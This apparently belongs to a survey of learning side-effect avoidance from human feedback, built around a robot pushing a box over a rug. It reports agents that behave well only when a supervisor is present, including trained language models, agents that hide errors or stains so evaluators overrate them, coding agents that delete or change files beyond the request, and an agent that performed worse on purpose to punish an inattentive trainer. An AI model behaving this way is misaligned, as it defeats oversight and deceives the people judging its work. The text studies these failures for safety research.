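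The 2025 paper by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extends the guarantee to cover earning high reward as well as avoiding catastrophe. The guarantee takes effect slowly when situations have many features. With n features, the bound on the total shortfall grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where T is the number of steps. Halving the bound on the average shortfall therefore takes 64 times as many steps with two features, and about four million times as many with ten. In both papers the mentor demonstrates an action before the agent moves, so the help is not evaluative feedback.

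### Simulated and imagined damage

In a simulator, the robot can ruin a rug without damaging a real one. TAMER and COACH would work there without changes, because the trainer still judges actions the robot has executed. But the simulator is hard to build, because a designer who left the rug out of the reward may leave it out of the simulator too. When Saisubramanian and colleagues let agents explore in a simulator, the simulator itself returned the penalty for each side effect, which requires already having the knowledge a trainer is meant to supply. Saunders and colleagues add that simulating people accurately is infeasible for many tasks, and that safety matters most in tasks involving people.

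An agent can learn its own simulator instead. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, do this with a method called ReQueST:

1. The agent collects experience and trains a model that predicts what follows each action.
2. It uses the model to compose imaginary runs, called trajectories.
3. The user labels each step of a trajectory as good, neutral or unsafe.
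4. The agent fits a reward function to the labels and composes new trajectories, until the user is satisfied.
5. Only then does the agent act on the learned reward in the real environment.

The agent composes these trajectories by searching for the τ that maximises J(τ) + λ log p(τ), where p(τ) is the trajectory's probability under the model and J(τ) is how useful a label on it would be. Each of the four versions of J favours a different kind of trajectory: those where the agent's reward estimates disagree, those with very high predicted reward, those with very low predicted reward, and those with new behaviour. The agent uses the low-reward version to look for accidents. A high λ keeps the trajectories realistic.

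Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users. In one task, the agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It trained in the corner far from the trap and then started near it when deployed. While learning the reward, ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state without entering one, and the deployed agent never entered the trap. Methods that used feedback only on real behaviour never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time. The size of this gap is less informative because the researchers designed the task to favour feedback on imagined behaviour.

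Reddy and colleagues collected the model's training data through random actions, which may themselves reach unsafe states, though they note that one model can serve many later tasks. The trajectories generated from the model also differ in how realistic they need to be. The trap task needed λ = 0, which allows impossible trajectories, whereas fully realistic ones worked best in a car-racing task. Real people, unlike simulated users, may not know how to label impossible images.

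Rahtz and colleagues then tried ReQueST with real people in the apple arena. To provide data for the model, twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena while trying to stay safe. For the reward, one contractor spent ten hours watching clips generated by the model and drawing a curve of how well the agent was doing at each moment. Training with ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, and all of these falls were contractors' mistakes while exploring. Leaving the unsafe runs out of the data did not significantly affect the finished agent's safety. The ReQueST agent collected two of the three apples on average, while the ordinary agent collected all three.

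When the feedback was simple labels of good, neutral or unsafe instead of curves, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed it eating an apple, so it had few examples of the task to learn from. This shortage may matter less for a robot that already has a task reward and needs labels only for side effects.

In ReQueST, the person judges actions as a TAMER trainer does, but before anyone has executed them. The method works best when danger is visible in advance, as at the edge of an arena. Rahtz and colleagues give the counterexample of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where safe and unsafe states differ very little. If no one has ever pushed a dirty box over a rug, the model probably won't predict the streak, so the trainer would have to recognise the danger from seeing the box on the rug.

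### A person who blocks the action

A person can stop the accident at the last moment instead of imagining it. In Saunders and colleagues' scheme, the agent proposes an action, and an overseer either allows it or substitutes a safe one. The agent receives a penalty when it is blocked, and the system records whether the overseer blocked each action. A classifier called the Blocker is trained on these records and later replaces the overseer for as long as the agent runs.

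Two of the researchers acted as overseers, and each game ran in slow motion for four and a half hours. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each of three games. With oversight, they caused none in Pong and none in Space Invaders, where a catastrophe meant shooting their own barriers. In Road Runner, where a catastrophe meant dying on the first level, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

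In Road Runner, the player can earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level. An earlier Blocker prevented the usual version of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found that it could wait in the top right corner to be killed, a position unlike those the Blocker had learned from. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell by a factor of 20, so a few mistaken labels had probably caused many of the deaths.

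The Blocker is set to stop doubtful actions too, so that as few catastrophes as possible get through. It therefore blocks some harmless actions, and nobody corrects these mistakes once the person has left, so the doormat would stay off limits here as well.

Blocking is feedback on a proposed action, and the substitute action is a correction. Blocking also requires a person who can react quickly and a harm that can still be averted at the last moment. A person can stop an agent from pushing a box onto a rug, but often can't stop it from losing a point in Pong, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier. Time is another limit. Saunders and colleagues estimate that overseeing an agent through all the ledges in another game, Montezuma's Revenge, would take at least a year.

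Recent work on robots uses a similar idea, in which the operator takes over the controls. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier method, RLIF, that turns the start of a takeover into a negative reward. This counts as feedback on executed actions, because the operator is reacting to what the robot has just done, but a quick operator can react before anything breaks. The penalty then falls on the approach to the rug and not on the crossing, which is the same problem that TAMER's far-sighted trainers cause for a planner. Most such systems need someone to watch throughout. In *UniIntervene++*, a second agent learns when to intervene, what to do instead and when to hand back control, with the human as backup.

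### Guarantees from yes-or-no answers

Blocking reduced accidents in the games tested, but with no guarantee that it would in others. In *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022) wanted a proof that an agent takes no unsafe action even during training. Their algorithm, SABRE, starts with a set of candidate rules about which actions are safe and one policy already known to be safe, such as staying still. It discards every rule that contradicts a label. The agent may take an action only if all the remaining rules class it as safe or if it comes from the known safe policy.

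The agent explores by heading for states where the remaining rules conflict. Suppose one rule permits pushing a box on rugs and another forbids it. The robot pushes the box to the edge of the rug and stops, because it is not allowed to take the disputed step. Between runs, the trainer sees a picture of the scene and says whether pushing forward would be safe. The rug is still clean when the trainer judges the push, because the robot has reached that state but has not taken the action.

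Bennett and colleagues prove that the number of labels grows much more slowly than the number of runs as the user demands better performance. Reducing the permitted shortfall in reward from 0.1 to 0.001 roughly triples the bound on labels but increases the bound on runs at least a hundredfold. In a simulated task with four actions and five steps per run, SABRE took no unsafe action in 7,000 runs. It needed labels for about 0.2 per cent of the state-action pairs it met, and its final policy was about as good as that of an ordinary learner that had taken many unsafe actions.

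The proof requires that the true rule be among the candidates and that the answers be correct. If every candidate is about surfaces and the real problem is a leaking box, the guarantee doesn't hold. Because SABRE queries only pairs on which the remaining rules disagree, it never returns to a pair that already has a label, so a mistaken "unsafe" is never corrected and a mistaken "safe" can allow the damage. Yes-or-no answers also require more questions than graded ones. When a graded score changes steadily, the agent can extrapolate to the point where it crosses from safe to unsafe. With yes-or-no labels, the agent can't tell where that point lies between the nearest safe and unsafe examples.

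Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, keep the label where TAMER has it, after the executed action. Their algorithm, LoBiSaRL, avoids harm by being pessimistic about which actions to execute. It takes an action only if

ℓ(s, a) − F ≥ z

where ℓ(s, a) is a low estimate of how safe the action is, F allows for how much worse things could get before the run ends, and z is the safety threshold. The allowance is there because an action can be harmless and still leave no safe choice afterwards. Wachi and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 km/h one metre from a brick wall.

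In 100 randomly generated grids, LoBiSaRL took no unsafe actions, compared with an average of 26.8 for an agent that ignored safety and 3.3 for one that checked only the current step. It earned 76 per cent of the reward of the agent that ignored safety, and the one-step checker earned 86 per cent. The experimenters generated the labels from the same kind of statistical model that the algorithm assumes, which is the best case for it. The algorithm also needs to know in advance which features matter and that they change gradually from one situation to the next, and it needs a cautious policy that keeps those changes small, such as driving slowly at a constant speed.

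LoBiSaRL can learn from executed actions without causing harm because it hardly depends on disapproval. If its guarantee holds, nearly every action it executes is safe, and each approval lets it move a little further from the cautious policy. This works poorly for a rug that begins abruptly in the next cell, because approvals on bare floor reveal little about the rug. The robot may keep taking the fourteen-move detour even if its owner was about to throw the rug away.

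## Side effects the trainer never sees

A trainer can only block or disapprove of a harm they know about. If they don't know about it, their feedback usually favours the harmful action. For example, they will tend to approve of the route over the rug because it is shorter and looks just as clean.

### Four ways to miss a stain

| Why the trainer misses it | On the rug | Label | What the agent learns |
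|---|---|---|---|
| It is out of view | The trainer is in the next room and sees only that the box arrived early | Approve, or none | Crossing is harmless, or nothing |
| It appears later | The streak is clear when wet and dries brown after the trainer has left | Approve | Crossing is harmless |
| The trainer doesn't recognise it as harm | The streak looks like part of the pattern | Approve | Crossing is harmless |
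| The agent's own behaviour hides it | The robot parks over the streak | Approve | Crossing and then parking there is better than going around |

A camera over the rug would help a trainer who is in the next room, but not one who mistakes the streak for part of the pattern. Lang and Forré (2025) separate these two problems in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. For example, someone may see every line of a mathematical proof and still be unable to tell whether it is correct. Both problems differ from those that arise when a trainer notices the streak but doesn't respond, or when the agent's state leaves out the rug.

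Suppose the trainer sees a fraction v of the robot's crossings and disapproves of those, but approves of the rest. With disapproval again counted as 10, a model that averages the labels gives each push a penalty of about 10v, so the three pushes add up to 30v. If the planner adds penalties to the number of moves, the robot keeps crossing when v is below about 13 per cent, because 30v is then less than the detour's four extra moves.

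If the trainer never sees a stain, every crossing adds another 0. The robot, which began with no information about rugs, now has evidence that they are safe to cross, and it may apply this to rugs in other rooms. Under COACH, each approval also makes crossing more likely, so training makes the side effect more frequent.

If the robot can detect the trainer, a learning algorithm that uses the trainer's presence as a feature can fit the labels better by learning a penalty of 10 per push when the trainer is in the room and 0 otherwise. The robot then goes around the rug only when the trainer is there.

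### Behaving well only under supervision

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, made this a standard test called the "absent supervisor". An agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one for each move. The short path crosses a yellow tile, which costs 30 points if a supervisor is present and nothing otherwise. The supervisor is present in a random half of the runs, and the agent can see which half. The researchers also keep a hidden score that subtracts the 30 points either way. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, gives these totals for the two paths:

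| Path | Reward, supervisor present | Reward, supervisor absent | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, over the tile | 17 | 47 | 17 |
| Long, around it | 41 | 41 | 41 |

The most rewarding policy is to take the long path under supervision and the short one otherwise. Both learning agents that Leike and colleagues tested took the short path when the supervisor was absent. An agent that couldn't detect the supervisor would expect 32 points from the short path, the average of 17 and 47, and would always take the long path. The researchers compare the problem to diesel cars that changed their behaviour when they detected an emissions test.

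Language models fail the test too. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four models a text version of it without explaining the rewards. All four preferred the short path whether or not the supervisor was present, so they were ignoring supervision rather than exploiting its absence. The researchers then trained smaller models on the visible reward. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, reached a reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. An agent that always crossed the tile would average a reward of less than 35, because it would lose 30 points in the supervised half of its runs, so this model had probably learned to avoid the tile under supervision and cross it otherwise. Before training, none of the smaller models showed such a gap between reward and hidden score.

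Gallego tried supplying the missing feedback. A language model planned its moves, received a warning after any step with a hidden penalty, even in runs without a supervisor, and rewrote its own safety rules between rounds. The warnings came from a program with access to the hidden score, which no human trainer has. With Gemini 3 Flash, the hidden score rose to 41 in every trial, compared with a median of 17 for a fixed prompt. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the median was only 25. In a separate test with Claude, false warnings on a fifth of the harmless steps brought the score back down to 17.

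More training can also make an agent's good behaviour depend more on what it believes about its overseer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares early and late versions of a model after leading each to believe either that its grader rewards honesty or that it rewards finishing the task. The belief had little effect on how often the early version falsified reports, but a large effect on how often the late version did.

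### Training on what the trainer believes

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give the problem a mathematical form. Their evaluator compares pairs of runs instead of approving single actions, but the same difficulty should arise with any feedback based on how good a run seems. The evaluator sees part of what happens, forms a belief about the rest, and judges the run by the total reward they expect under that belief. If G(s) is the true total for a run s, and G_obs(s) is the total the evaluator expects after watching it, the evaluator can make two kinds of error:

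overestimation: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

underestimation: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

An algorithm that takes the feedback at face value learns G_obs, and so trains the policy whose runs look best. Lang and colleagues compare this policy with the truly best one and define two failures:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy looks better than the truly best one, and the evaluator overestimates it by more on average.
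- **Overjustification:** the evaluator underestimates the policy by less on average, but it performs worse than the truly best one.

Suppose the trainer sees only how long the job took and how the room looks afterwards. The robot crosses the rug and uses an eleventh move to park over the stain. With a penalty of 30 for the stain, the true total is −41, compared with −14 for the detour. If the trainer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of a stain under the robot, they would estimate the total at −11 − 0.05 × 30 = −12.5, which is better than the detour. They would prefer the detour only if they thought the chance was above 10 per cent. This is deceptive inflation, and it doesn't require the robot to intend to deceive.

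A very suspicious trainer creates the opposite problem, called overjustification. If the trainer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a hidden stain even after a detour, the detour looks like −23 and a twenty-move route in full view looks like −20, so the robot learns to waste six moves on being seen.

The main theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations and the algorithm has unlimited feedback. If the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, the learned policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs software and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can suppress error messages, so a failed installation can leave no trace. In simulation, the learned policy switched from hiding errors to logging them honestly at exactly the level of evaluator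 suspicion the theory predicted.

Knowing the evaluator's beliefs helps, but not always. Lang and colleagues took four cases where ordinary training had failed and gave the algorithm a simulated evaluator's exact beliefs. It found the best policy in three. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so no amount of feedback could distinguish the two behaviors.

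Lang and Forré develop this approach by crediting feedback to what the evaluator believes happened. They cite an earlier experiment in which people watched a simulated robot hand on video and approved because they thought it was grasping a ball, when the hand was only in front of the ball. An algorithm that accounted for this mistake could credit the approval to grasping. Similarly, if the trainer approves because they think the robot went around the rug, the approval should count towards the detour. The work is theoretical and doesn't establish how to find out what a real trainer believes. Those beliefs can also change. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) reports a human study in which simple interventions shifted people's beliefs about an agent's abilities, and those beliefs affected the preferences they gave.

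### Coding agents that finish the task and change other things

A user who asks a software agent to test a function may read the result without checking which files the agent created or changed. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents go beyond such requests. Its benchmark has about 7,400 tasks based on 115 real code repositories, covering writing code, managing files, and running or testing functions. It checks for 11 kinds of violation. A program detects seven of them by comparing the code and files with what they should be after the task, and a language model looks for the other four in the agent's logs.

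The table gives the percentage of runs with each problem when agents had to run or test a function.

| Agent and model | Failed the task | Created unrequested files | Changed unrelated files | Changed the environment unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.5 | 79 | 8.5 | 28 |
| smolagents, GPT-5 | 11.5 | 41 | 10.5 | 2.5 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 31.5 | 21 | 13 | 16.5 |
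| OpenHands, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 14.5 | 30 | 53 |

Claude Code almost always completed the task, so a user who checked only for completion would have approved nearly every run, including those that produced unrequested files. On other tasks, in 59 per cent of runs OpenHands with GPT-5 changed the existing description of the function it was completing, and in 24 per cent of file-management runs smolagents with GPT-5 deleted files it should have kept.

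Many of these unrequested changes may be harmless or minor, such as a leftover test script, but a deleted file can be a disaster. The judgement of task success is fairly rough, since the language model agreed with human annotators only 72 per cent of the time, compared with 92.5 per cent for changes to the environment. All the agents used models from 2025, so current rates may differ. Do and colleagues didn't train agents on approval, so the benchmark shows how much a trainer could miss, but not what an agent would learn as a result.

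Their remedy gives the agent guidelines and narrower tools, such as an editor that can change only one function, and doesn't depend on anyone noticing side effects. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it cut the average violation rate by 52 per cent for smolagents and 32 per cent for OpenHands. Guidelines alone had mixed results.

### Showing the trainer more, or learning less from them

One possible remedy, based on the benchmark's before-and-after comparison, is to show the trainer a list of everything that changed. A computer can easily list changes to files, but for a room, someone has to install sensors and decide what they record. The trainer also has to read through changes that nobody minds, such as the box's new position. Do and colleagues had to filter out temporary files and inspect some changes by hand. A list would reveal a deleted file, or a stain under the robot if a sensor could detect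 it, but not damage that appears later. It also doesn't help a trainer who reads "new brown mark on rug" and assumes the mark belongs there. A critic model could read longer logs, but it may make the same mistake.

Recordings let the trainer judge events they missed, but watching them takes time. They can also preserve a misleading view, as the video of the robot hand did. The trainer doesn't have to watch every recording, though. Leike and colleagues suggest random inspections, so that the agent always has a reason to behave as if someone were watching. In their test, the short path scores six points more than the long path and a penalty subtracts 30, so inspecting more than one run in five would make the long path the better choice. This works only if the agent can't tell which runs the trainer will inspect. Recordings make that easier, because the trainer can choose at random after the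 runs are over.

When harm appears later, the trainer can wait before giving a label. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 200 people use a shopping chatbot to find a product with a required feature. The participants rated the chatbot, learned whether anything they had bought met the requirement, and rated it again. The average rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65 out of 5 for a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and the regret rate was 64 per cent. For one trained on ratings given after the outcome, the average went from 3.69 to 3.71, and the regret rate was 23 per cent. In training, a language model played the customer and simulated the outcomes, so the study does not show whether people give better training labels after a delay.

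Waiting for a real outcome slows learning, and the robot takes many other actions between the push and its label. Simulating the outcome avoids the wait, but the simulator has to predict the stain. Hindsight also doesn't help if the robot is still parked over the stain when the trainer returns.

The remaining remedy is to treat unobserved steps as unlabelled. Frye and Feige did this in the absent-supervisor test by training their agent only in runs with a supervisor, using 50 queries to a simulated trainer. When they removed the supervisor, the agent never took the shortcut in 100 trials. It took the best path in 96 of them and ran into a wall in the other four, because the grid looked different without the supervisor. The agent had no evidence that the shortcut was safe without a supervisor, but its good behaviour depended on the supervised and unsupervised grids being similar enough for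 its training to carry over.

Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, formalize the distinction by giving an unobserved reward its own symbol, ⊥, instead of recording it as 0. If a supervisor leaves, the agent stops seeing rewards, but its task remains the same. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives an example in which the agent can give up some reward to turn monitoring on. Once it has learned where the reward is, its best policy is to leave monitoring off and collect the reward without seeing it. This is safe because an unseen reward or penalty still counts in full, whereas in the absent-supervisor test the visible penalty is removed when the supervisor is absent.

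Some rewards may never be observable. Kazemipour and colleagues have the agent assume the worst possible value for these once it has explored enough. A robot following this rule would avoid pushing a box through a room that no trainer ever enters, even if the floor were bare and the route much shorter. The method also assumes that the monitor either reveals the true reward or reveals nothing. This assumption fails when the robot parks over a stain and the trainer, seeing a clean room, confidently approves. The robot cannot tell that it should treat this approval as missing.

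## Too much praise, silence and tired trainers

Many trainers are slow to press "disapprove", even when they notice a side effect and recognise it as harmful. In experiments, people approve more often than they disapprove, often give no signal, and give fewer signals as time passes. Most of this evidence comes from teaching tasks such as Tetris, so it is only an indirect guide to how people react to side effects.

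### Most trainers praise more than they criticise

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, bring together earlier evidence that trainers praise more than they criticise. In an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, 69.8 per cent of all signals were positive. Even in the first quarter of training, when the agent was generally at its worst, 16 of the 18 trainers gave more positive signals than negative ones. Knox and Stone also counted the signals from 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, 27 on Tetris and 19 on a task in which a car must climb out from between two hills. Of these trainers, 45 gave more praise than criticism and one gave equal amounts. The 45 included the trainers of eight Tetris agents that could not clear even ten lines a game.

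This positivity bias need not harm an agent with a discount factor of 0. If a trainer adds half a point to every score, the best action in each state still has the highest score. The bias becomes a problem when an agent adds up the praise it expects over many steps.

### Going in circles to collect praise

Suppose the trainer approves of every tidy push over bare floor. A robot that maximises its total approval can then do better by pushing the box round and round the room than by delivering it, because delivery ends the run and the praise stops. Knox and Stone call such a loop a "positive circuit" and first described the problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. If the loop gives an average reward of 0.5 per step, its total value at γ = 0.99 is 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50, so the reward for delivering the box would have to be more than 50. At γ = 1 the loop's value is infinite, so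 no finite reward for delivery can match it.

Their 2014 paper reports six experiments on this problem. In the four grid experiments, people recruited online taught a simulated robot to reach water as fast as possible, pressing one key for reward (+1) and another for punishment (−1). The agent predicted these signals as TAMER does, then used the predictions as its reward when planning. In some versions the run ended when the robot reached the water, while in the others the robot went back to the start and continued, so reaching the water did not cut off the praise.

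| Task | Trainers | Effect on performance | Praise and criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, run ends at goal | 19, from recordings | All 19 agents did as badly as possible at γ = 1, and 18 did at γ = 0.99 | 18 of the 19 had given more praise |
| Grid, run ends at goal | 42 | Success fell as γ rose | 28 of the 42 gave more praise |
| Grid, run continues | 107 | Success was similar at every γ below 1 | More praise went with more success at γ of 0.9 or less |
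| Grid, γ = 0.99, two ways of planning | 59 | Agents that planned mainly around their current position did worse | More praise went with less success only if the run ended at the goal |
| Car, run continues | The same 19 | Better than when the run ended, but still poor above γ = 0.9 | Same recordings |
| Grid with a pit, γ = 0.99 | 59 | Best when the run continued and the agent planned over the whole grid | More praise when the run continued |

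In the second experiment, the agents that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of praise to criticism than the agents that did, at every discount factor. Knox and Stone then searched the 42 learned reward functions for loops with a positive total reward and found at least one in 35 of them. The seven trainers who avoided such loops had all given less than 0.63 units of praise for each unit of criticism. Half the trainers who gave more criticism than praise still created a loop of this kind.

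Trainers adapt to the agent. When γ was 0, everyone gave mostly praise, but when it was 0.99 or higher, most people gave mostly criticism. One trainer, whose agent had a γ of 0.9, reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. People can evidently learn to be harsher when praise has no useful effect, though few became harsh enough.

Letting the run continue solved the problem on the small grid, where the agent could recalculate the value of all 30 states about 40 times per step. In larger problems, an agent has to concentrate on states near its current position. Praise then makes familiar states look valuable, while distant ones keep their starting value of 0. As a result, the agent stays where people have already praised it. Knox and Stone therefore recommend agents that value only the next signal for practical use.

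### Ten approvals and one stain

Positivity bias can also make an agent accept a side effect. Suppose a job takes eleven steps, and the trainer approves of ten (+1 each) and disapproves of the one that stains the rug (−1), for a total of +9. If the alternative is to stand still and earn nothing, an agent that gives enough weight to future praise will do the job and stain the rug. When the stain comes first and the ten approved steps follow, any discount factor γ above about 0.5 is enough. An agent with γ = 0 considers only the feedback it predicts for its next action, so it avoids the staining step, predicted at −1, whenever another available action has a higher prediction.

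In the room with the detour, adding up praise gives the right answer, but partly because the detour is longer. The route over the rug has seven approved moves and three disapproved ones, for a total of +4, while the fourteen-move detour scores +14. By the same count, a pointless thirty-move tour of the bare floor would score +30.

A penalty function avoids this problem if it records approval as 0, as Saisubramanian and colleagues do. Ten approved steps then can't offset the stain's penalty of 10, and the robot's own reward of −1 per move discourages it from wandering. But a lenient trainer who approves of some stains still lowers the average penalty, as does one who misses them.

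Knox and Stone considered making every signal negative but rejected the idea because a trainer could then no longer show the agent which endings are good. In their grid, a pit was closer to the start than the water was, so an agent that received only punishment could receive less of it by heading for the pit. Similarly, a robot that counts only moves and penalties might tip the box down the stairs after three moves, unless its task reward marks that ending as a failure.

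### The price of valuing only the next signal

An agent with a discount factor (γ) of 0 learns which step to take but doesn't learn what goal the steps lead to. Knox and Stone tested the successful agents from their third experiment in situations they had not been trained for. They blocked the best path two cells below the goal, leaving a longer way round. Nine of the 19 agents trained at γ = 0.99 still reached the goal, as did one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and one of 12 at γ = 1. None did at values below 0.9. When the agents started from ten places off the usual path, 18 of the 19 trained at γ = 0.99 reached the goal from all ten. This result is harder to interpret, because agents with different discount factors may have visited those places more or less often during training.

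So the trainer of a short-sighted agent has to supervise it step by step, and teach it again if someone leaves a chair in the detour. Methods for side effects avoid much of this work by using a planner. The work returns when a harmless-looking step leads to unavoidable harm. Suppose a narrow passage leads only to the rug, and the robot cannot turn the box around inside it. A robot that considers only the next signal will enter unless the trainer disapproves at the entrance. A planner that adds up future penalties can predict the harm without that signal if its model includes where the passage leads.

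### What a trainer's silence means

Often the trainer gives no feedback. TAMER ignores these moments, which is safe but wastes information if the trainer's silence follows a pattern. How much we can learn from a silence depends on how often that trainer stays silent after good actions and after bad ones.

Suppose one action in five is bad, and two trainers both stay silent after half of the bad actions. The first also stays silent after 30 per cent of good actions. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an action was bad, given silence, is

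P(bad | silence) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.10 / 0.34 ≈ 0.29

The second trainer rarely bothers to praise and stays silent after 90 per cent of good actions:

P(bad | silence) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.10 / 0.82 ≈ 0.12

The same silence raises the probability of harm from 0.20 to 0.29 with one trainer and lowers it to 0.12 with the other. Silence suggests disapproval from the first trainer and approval from the second, so a system that always interprets it the same way would be wrong about one of them.

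Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, built this reasoning into a learning algorithm. Their model has three numbers: ε is the chance that the trainer misjudges an action, μ⁺ is the chance of silence after an action the trainer thinks is correct, and μ⁻ is the chance of silence after one the trainer thinks is wrong. The probability of silence is then

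after a correct action: (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

after a wrong action: εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

With ε = 0, both trainers above have μ⁻ = 0.5, while one has μ⁺ = 0.3 and the other has μ⁺ = 0.9. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal, both lines give the same value, so silence provides no information about the action.

Real trainers differ in when they give feedback. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, sorted 227 training sessions by whether people responded to more than half of the correct actions and more than half of the wrong ones. In 125 sessions, people usually rewarded correct actions but didn't respond to wrong ones, much as a dog trainer withholds a treat. In 93 they usually responded to both. They mainly punished in only six, and seldom responded at all in three. So when people teach a task, their silence is much more likely to mean that an action was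 wrong than that it was fine.

That may not carry over to side effects. The participants were teaching a virtual dog to chase rats, and every correct move deserved praise. Someone watching a robot that already knows its job may not praise it for a clean floor and may comment only when it causes damage. Silence would then usually mean "fine", as it did with the second trainer. Neither study tested this, so a designer should measure a trainer's habits before interpreting their silence.

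Loftin and colleagues' second algorithm, I-SABL, learns these habits during training. It checks how often the trainer responded to correct and wrong actions in situations where explicit feedback has already made the correct action fairly clear. In a study with 43 users, of whom 26 finished training at least one dog, I-SABL learned the whole task in 50 per cent of sessions. SABL, a simpler version that assumed silence was equally likely after correct and wrong actions, did so in 23 per cent. In Loftin and colleagues' first study, SABL had done better than two other learners, with 53 per cent against 17 per cent for one that ignored silence and 19 per cent for one that counted it as a score of zero. But SABL effectively ignores silence too, so its advantage there must have come from how it handled explicit feedback. I-SABL's gain over SABL is therefore better evidence that interpreting silence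 helps.

### Trainers who tire

I-SABL assumes that a trainer's habits stay the same, so it still counts silence as evidence after a trainer stops paying attention. Suppose the robot treats each silence as independent evidence. If the second trainer falls asleep while the robot crosses the rug five times, its estimated probability that crossing is bad falls from 20 per cent to about 1 per cent. If the first trainer falls asleep while the robot takes a harmless route five times, its estimated probability that the route is bad rises from 20 per cent to about 76 per cent.

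Loftin and colleagues cite earlier research that found that people can give less feedback over time, and that mistakes by the agent can bring the rate back up. A falling rate may therefore mean that the trainer is tired or that there is less to correct. The second finding is only partly reassuring for side effects, because the agent has to make a mistake first and the trainer has to notice it.

In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues (2013) tested two ways to keep trainers interested. Over seven days, 51 people spent as long as they liked training TAMER agents to play Tetris. A control group of 16 saw the ordinary game. Another 16 also saw a bar chart of the lines their agent had cleared in each game, and 19 saw a chart of how uncertain the agent was about each move. The agent counted as uncertain when its situation was unlike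 those that had already received feedback.

| Group | Extra training time | Extra feedback | Average lines cleared by the final agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | – | – | 926.5 |
| Performance chart | 220% | 165% | 1,241.8 |
| Uncertainty chart | 128% | 390% | 645.1 |

Both charts kept people training longer, but the group that gave the most feedback trained the worst agents. The differences in lines cleared were not statistically significant, so the charts may not have caused them. Li and colleagues suspect that people tried to improve whatever the chart measured, and gave feedback to shrink the uncertainty bars even in positions that mattered little for the game. A designer who wants feedback about side effects could try a chart of damage, though it could show only damage the system can already detect.

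Li and colleagues also describe an earlier agent that deliberately chose worse actions whenever feedback became sparse, in effect punishing the trainer for not paying attention. It received feedback more often than ordinary TAMER agents but performed worse. In Tetris, such behaviour loses a few lines, but a robot that pushed its box onto the rug to get its trainer's attention would cause the harm it was supposed to learn to avoid.

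A different approach is to plan for the trainer's departure. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, simulated an observer who responds to each step only with a certain probability and leaves for good after 30 episodes. They tested agents in a small maze and in a game where a taxi picks up a passenger. Less frequent feedback hurt every method, and Deep TAMER particularly badly. Once the observer left, Deep TAMER apparently stopped improving, because it had no other source of information. DQN-TAMER continued to improve. It chooses the action with the highest value of

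α_q · Q̂(s, a) + α_h · Ĥ(s, a)

where Q̂ is the estimated long-term task reward, Ĥ is the predicted human signal, and the two α's are weights. Both weights start at 1, but the agent multiplies α_h by 0.9999 at every step, which halves the human's influence about every 6,900 steps. The agent follows the person at first and the task reward later.

Reducing α_h, the weight on the human term, toward zero suits a maze, where the task reward covers everything that matters and the person only helps the agent learn faster. It would be a mistake when the person is teaching the agent to avoid side effects. The box-pushing robot's task reward does not include the rug, so as α_h approached zero, the robot would return to the shortest route and stain the rug again. Its designer would have to keep the human term at full weight or store the penalties separately.

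The simulated observer also gives more consistent feedback than a tired person would. It rewards every step that reduces the distance to the goal, punishes every other step, and responds at a steady rate until it leaves. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) criticises such synthetic feedback because real feedback is biased towards praise, depends on the agent's current behaviour and changes over time. Arakawa and colleagues also ran one demonstration with a real person, using a camera to read happy faces as approval and expressions such as anger or disgust as disapproval. The system misread about 15 per cent of expressions, but a small robot car still learned its way through a maze. Reading faces might capture reactions from people too tired to press a button, though only while they are still watching.

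### Users who approve almost everything

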